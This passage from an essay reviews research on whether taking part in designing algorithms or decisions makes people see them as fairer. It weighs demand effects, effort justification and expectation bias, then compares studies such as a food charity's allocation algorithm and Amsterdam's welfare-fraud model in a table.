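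Online workers have a reason to please researchers, who rate their work. Fulay and colleagues, for instance, recruited only people with approval ratings above 95 per cent. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes an attempt to manipulate results by pressing participants in opposite directions, in a laboratory and on the online platforms Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The pressure did not remove or reverse any expected differences in behaviour, but in larger online samples it could create a difference where none should exist. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, is more reassuring.

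*Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) gives more cause for concern. It includes a thought experiment about the virtual-reality illusion that a virtual body is one's own. Participants gave the answers the hypothesis predicted without having experienced the illusion. People who read about Kim's loan could similarly have worked out that an appeal is supposed to make a decision fairer. If so, demand effects could lead some short experiments to overstate the benefits of participation, but they would not explain why others find no effect.

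These findings are easier to reconcile when we consider who is being compared. In an experiment, both groups may want to please the researcher, so much of the resulting inflation in their ratings cancels out. Suppose nurses would privately rate a schedule 4 out of 7, a workshop adds half a point, and politeness adds a full point whether or not they attended. Those who attended say 5.5 and the others say 5, so the difference between them is the half-point the workshop added. A researcher who interviews only those who attended cannot separate that half-point from the politeness. If the workshop makes people more polite, even the comparison will overstate its benefit.

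Fulay and colleagues also held 22 follow-up interviews, which show how the choice of method can change a study's conclusions. One person who had talked to the AI interviewer said, "I did feel heard... I really did", and another called the process "really fair". A case study might have used these remarks as evidence that interviews build trust, but the survey found no clear increase in trust.

Comparison groups can also mislead. One participant who was not interviewed thought that being able to speak gave the interviewed participants an advantage, because it "gave meat to their vote." People who feel left out may give lower ratings, which would make the interview look more effective than it was.

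### Gratitude, effort and expectations

Two of the charity's participants said they were grateful to it after seeing how hard it was to choose between similar recipients. People from the recipient organisations also relied on the charity for free food, which gave them a reason not to call its new algorithm unfair. But gratitude does not always distort people's judgment, since someone who learns that a decision is difficult may reasonably judge the people making it less harshly.

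People also tend to value things more when they have worked hard for them, perhaps because they do not want to feel they wasted their time. Psychologists call this effort justification. A nurse who has given up ten evenings to help design a schedule has a motive to think it fair, even if managers ignored everything she said. If this explains the case studies, approval should increase with the work people put in, whether or not they had any influence.

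The interview experiment is a weak test of this idea because 45 minutes is not much work. Pay also complicates the comparison. Both teams paid $10 an hour, but for an online worker who takes a job for the money, the pay justifies most of the effort, while a charity supporter who keeps coming back for a year probably has other motives. V6 is a partial counterexample, because she put considerable effort into her model and still came to trust the charity less.

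Expectations could have a similar effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) warns that many user studies may favour new technology because people expect it to help. Studies of participation may have the same bias, since participation has a good reputation. The paper recommends asking about expectations before and after people use a system. Before a workshop, for example, a hospital could ask nurses how much fairer they expect it to make the schedule. If only those with high expectations report an improvement, the workshop may have done little.

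### Comparing the studies

The table compares studies that involved people for anything from a few minutes to more than a year.

| Study | Length | Stake | Real influence | Comparison group | Measure | Did it seem fairer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity's algorithm | A year | Food, driving and workload, but no effects yet | Over the rules | None | Interviews | Yes |
| Hunton's newspaper software | Part of a software project | Tools for daily work | In some groups | Yes, random | Ratings of the procedure | Yes |
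| Hunton and Beeler's accounting software | 19 months | Tools for daily work | In one group | Yes | Attitude to the system | Not measured, but attitudes improved |
| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model | Three meetings over several months | Benefits and privacy | Over variables, not over whether to proceed | None | Formal advice | No, members still objected |
| Dividing snacks | About an hour | Snacks worth $1 to $5 | Over the result | None, only earlier ratings | Ratings of the result | Yes |
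| Students' workload | One laboratory session | Amount of work | In one group | Yes, random | Fairness ratings | Yes, most with influence |
| Interview before policy votes | 45 minutes, then a vote a week later | None | None | Yes, but recruited separately | Trust in the process | No clear change in trust |
| Appeals against moderation | A brief online task | Hypothetical | None | Yes | Fairness ratings | No |
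| Kim's loan | A brief online task | A fictional person's | Only a possible appeal | Yes, random | Ratings of the procedure | Yes |

Participants' real influence explains these results better than the length of the study does. An hour was enough to change opinions about the snacks, while months of meetings did not win over Amsterdam's Participation Council. People who could change the rules or the result usually had a higher opinion of them, and the two online studies with disappointing results gave people no power. Influence is not always necessary, however, since students who commented on a workload that was already final still thought it fairer than students who had no say.

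Studies that give people more influence often have weaker methods. The food charity and snack studies gave people real power but had no comparison group. The experiments on interviews and appeals, which did have comparison groups, gave people no power. The better results in the first two studies could come from the influence, the weaker methods, or both.

The workload experiment helps separate them, because it combined influence with random assignment, and students who spoke before the decision still gave the highest ratings. But those students also got a lighter workload than the one first proposed. Hunton's newspaper experiment is the only study in the table that combines a real project, real influence, random assignment and ratings of fairness, but there are doubts about his data.
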